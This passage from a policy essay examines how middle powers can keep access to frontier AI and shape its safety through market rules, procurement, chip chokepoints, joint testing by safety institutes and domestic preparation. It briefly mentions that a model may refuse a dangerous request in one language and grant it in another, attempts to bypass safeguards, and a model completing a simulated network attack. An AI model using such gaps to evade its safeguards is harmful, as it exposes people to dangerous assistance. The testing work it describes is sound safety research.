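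Allies had protested throughout. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reported that Washington would not heed Britain's pleas. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. This pressure may have helped, but officials said they lifted the order because Anthropic had worked with them to address the risks, Euronews (2026) reported. The company had added software to block attempts to bypass the safeguards.

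The order did little harm to ordinary sector deployment. Anthropic's other models kept working, as did open-weight models and narrow tools that run on local hardware, so a clinic or farm service that relied on these would not have been affected. The order did the most harm abroad to cyber defenders and safety institutes that needed the newest models for their work. For about three weeks, their countries could not study the American models that most worried the US government.

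### Market access and procurement

A government can require companies to meet conditions before they sell in its territory, as the EU does through its AI Act. This works best for a large market. A developer would probably accept an extra test to keep its European customers, but might delay launching in a country of five million people.

Even the EU, with its large market, has had only limited access to Mythos. It negotiated access but lost it within days because of the American order. In September, after months of talks, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 but had no access to its successor, Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is hard to tell how much the size of the EU's market helped it get even this access.

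Governments can also write safety conditions into their contracts with AI suppliers, such as prompt notice of incidents or a right to see test results. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that middle powers coordinate procurement to gain leverage. A supplier would find a joint contract harder to refuse than one from a single health ministry, though the countries would first have to agree on the terms.

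The most prominent attempt to use procurement in this way came from the United States, which sought to remove a developer's limits. After Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance, the US Department of War (formerly the defence department) labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that designation. A directive of 5 June then required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products. Anthropic went to court and did not give way. If one of the world's richest customers cannot dictate terms to an AI company, a ministry with a modest budget is unlikely to do so alone.

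Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that wide adoption can protect a country's access, because a company would lose more money by cutting off a large customer. It also recommends that middle powers host secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Neither would have prevented the June shutdown. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and good reason to keep them, but the government made the decision. A data centre in Europe would not have helped, because the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. Adoption may still shorten an interruption, since the lost sales gave Anthropic a strong reason to get the order lifted quickly.

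### Supply-chain chokepoints

Frontier developers need advanced chips, and the factories that make them need equipment from a handful of companies in countries such as the Netherlands and Japan. Making this equipment is a chokepoint, a stage of production that only a few firms can carry out. In principle, the countries where these firms are based could refuse to supply anyone who ignores basic safety standards.

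*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the positions of 47 countries and territories in this chain, using a framework of 137 elements that range from helium to data-centre capacity. Swiss-based companies supply nine of the elements, but only one is produced or carried out in Switzerland. Vietnam's own firms supply one element, while four are located on its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips. Neither kind of position amounts to government control, because a Swiss company may have its factories abroad, beyond the reach of Swiss inspectors, and a foreign owner could move a Vietnamese plant elsewhere.

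Many governments may also be overlooking strengths they already have. In the 117 policy documents that Liu, Turobov and colleagues studied, about a third of all references to the supply chain concerned four elements, including public subsidies and data. A third of the elements received no mention. A government that has never listed its country's specialised suppliers would struggle to use them as leverage in negotiations.

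The best-known use of a chokepoint came in January 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands agreed to align their export controls with the American ones (Quah 2026, *US Economic Statecraft, Asian Economic Diplomacy*). The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China the previous October, but Chinese buyers could still have turned to Dutch and Japanese firms. Washington needed both countries' cooperation to make its policy work, which is good evidence that middle powers can hold something a superpower wants.

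Dutch export controls on chipmaking equipment are only limited evidence that a country without frontier developers can use a chokepoint for its own purposes. The United States chose the target, aimed to restrain a rival, and made no promise to test its own models in return. If the Dutch government withheld equipment until American developers met a safety standard, it would be acting against the industry of its main military ally, and Washington could retaliate with tariffs or by restricting access to American software. Developers could also keep training models for years with the chips they already have. A chokepoint may therefore be more useful for quietly negotiating continued access than for forcing developers to meet safety standards.

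### Joint testing by safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Commission cooperate on testing through a network of safety institutes that began in 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

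Members have run at least three joint exercises. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). That matters to a country whose citizens do not speak English, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in one language and grant it in another. The third exercise dealt with AI agents, and the AI Security Institute described the exercise's aim as building common methods. By 2026 the network had published a document on best practice.

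Shared methods reduce the free-rider problem a little, because a small institute can contribute one part of a test and use the whole. But they don't give the network any power to delay a release. The network's most powerful member, America's testing centre, also has its own aims. Its parent body, NIST (2026), said in a February 2026 statement on the network that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

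Britain's institute had the best access of any outside the United States, so its experience is a fair test of what expertise can achieve. In April 2026 it found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. In September, however, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access, although comparable American organisations received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. Anthropic did not explain its decision at the time.

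A government spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier, so the case may be an exception. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more such cases, because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should require testing.

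A compulsory test would give Britain a legal right to refuse a model that its testers had not seen, but it would not oblige Anthropic to offer that model in Britain, where access to Mythos 5.1 was already limited to approved partners. The institute can still make itself useful enough that developers want its help. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so a developer that excludes it also loses something.

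### Coalitions

No middle power has much influence alone, so many proposals depend on countries acting together. The June restrictions gave allies an unusually clear common interest. At the G7, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models, but the United States made no commitment while the restrictions were in force. The allies regained access because the United States reversed its decision, without any agreed protection against new restrictions.

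Elbridge Colby, a senior American defence official, argued in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. He has a motive to say so, because his government gains from dealing with them one by one, but aligning would be hard for them. Japan and the Netherlands have chip equipment to bargain with, while others are mainly customers. India wants to keep using Chinese open models, which some American allies would prefer to avoid. A coalition could also break up if one member were offered privileged access.

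In an interview by Reed, the policy researcher Anton Leicht made a much more expensive proposal, for a group of allied democracies to build their own frontier models at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That would give the group secure access and perhaps a seat in negotiations about safety. It would also add another competitor to the race, and a new developer trying to catch up has a strong reason to skimp on safety. A coalition formed to reduce catastrophic risk would therefore first have to impose binding safety rules on its own laboratory.

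The largest powers can also settle matters without the others, though the columnist Gideon Rachman writes in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that the presidents of the United States, China and Russia agreed on nothing significant when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make smaller nations more dependent. Even so, a coalition of middle powers can do some good without matching either superpower. It can share warnings about incidents, agree on one set of tests and keep open the emergency contacts it would need in a crisis.

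### Carnegie's four scenarios

Whether a country should put its money into adoption depends on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy considers four scenarios, based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

| Speed of progress | Gap between best and cheap models | Scenario | What adoption offers |
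|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | The best bet: good tools are cheap and there is time to use them well |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Essential, but institutions may not keep up |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Good returns for countries that keep access |
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | Exposure to any supplier or government that cuts off the best models |

Winter-Levy defines Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap. The other three are placed in the table based on their names, and the last column is inferred from the two variables.

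Adoption is the most promising strategy when progress is slow and the gap is small. A country can then buy from several suppliers or run an open model itself, and it gains an advantage by training people and reorganising its hospitals and firms. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adoption. But its advice is about adopting frontier models, so when the gap is large, it depends on continued access to them.

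In Chokepoint World, adoption leaves a country badly exposed. Developers have learned to stop rivals from copying their models' abilities, and a few companies gain a large lead. The United States then has the ability and a reason to restrict access to models with military uses. A country that has built its economy around those models could suddenly lose them, while one that has stuck to cheap models would fall behind. Some governments might protect themselves by aligning closely with a superpower, but Chatham House warns that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change.

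These scenarios mostly concern access and economic standing, and catastrophic risk varies across them somewhat differently. A small gap protects a country from being cut off, but it also lets criminals soon get abilities close to those of the best models. If progress is also fast, defenders have only months to prepare. A large gap keeps dangerous abilities in fewer hands but leaves the world relying on a few developers to control very powerful systems. The scenario that best suits adoption has slow progress, which also gives safety institutes the most time.

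In June 2026, access to the leading American models briefly worked as it would in Chokepoint World. The economic effects were mild because the gap between those models and the alternatives was still small, and most users could switch to another model. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, describes how quickly open models catch up as the great equaliser "for now". If they stop catching up, an order like the one of 12 June would do far more damage, and other countries might have no substitute to use while they wait for access to return.

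Winter-Levy thinks leverage at a chokepoint is worth having in almost every scenario, especially the dangerous ones. This is good advice for a country that already has an important supplier. A country without one may need decades to build one, as Taiwan did after it invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and the outcome of the AI race may be clear long before then.

### Preparing at home

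A government with no influence abroad can still reduce the harm a catastrophe would do at home. It can keep hospitals running when their software fails, detect unusual infections early and stock protective equipment. Most of the benefit stays within its borders, so the free-rider problem is much weaker.

The same country would bear 4% of a $50 trillion loss, or $2 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% and $1 billion of preparation would reduce the country's own losses by 10%, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.1 × $2 trillion, or $2 billion, which is twice the cost. Spending the same money on global prevention would bring the country only $0.2 billion. Preparation would break even at a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, or a lower one if it also helped in an ordinary epidemic or power cut. These figures are invented too, and the result depends heavily on the assumed 10% reduction.

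For some dangers, that percentage could be close to zero. A backup generator would do little against a lasting loss of human control over AI, and no country can be sure of isolating itself from an engineered pathogen. Only prevention would help in such cases, and the world would still spend too little on it.

A country may also need help from abroad to prepare. A hospital's defenders might want a frontier model to find flaws before attackers do, and the June order showed that they could lose access to it without warning. The country can prepare for that by having an open-weight model ready and agreeing with its neighbours to share warnings and fixes. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers do better when they work together.

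Domestic spending can also help prevent catastrophes. Suppose a $1 billion national testing programme saved $0.8 billion by keeping unreliable AI out of public services, and the resulting reduction in global risk was worth $0.2 billion to the country. The programme would then pay for itself.
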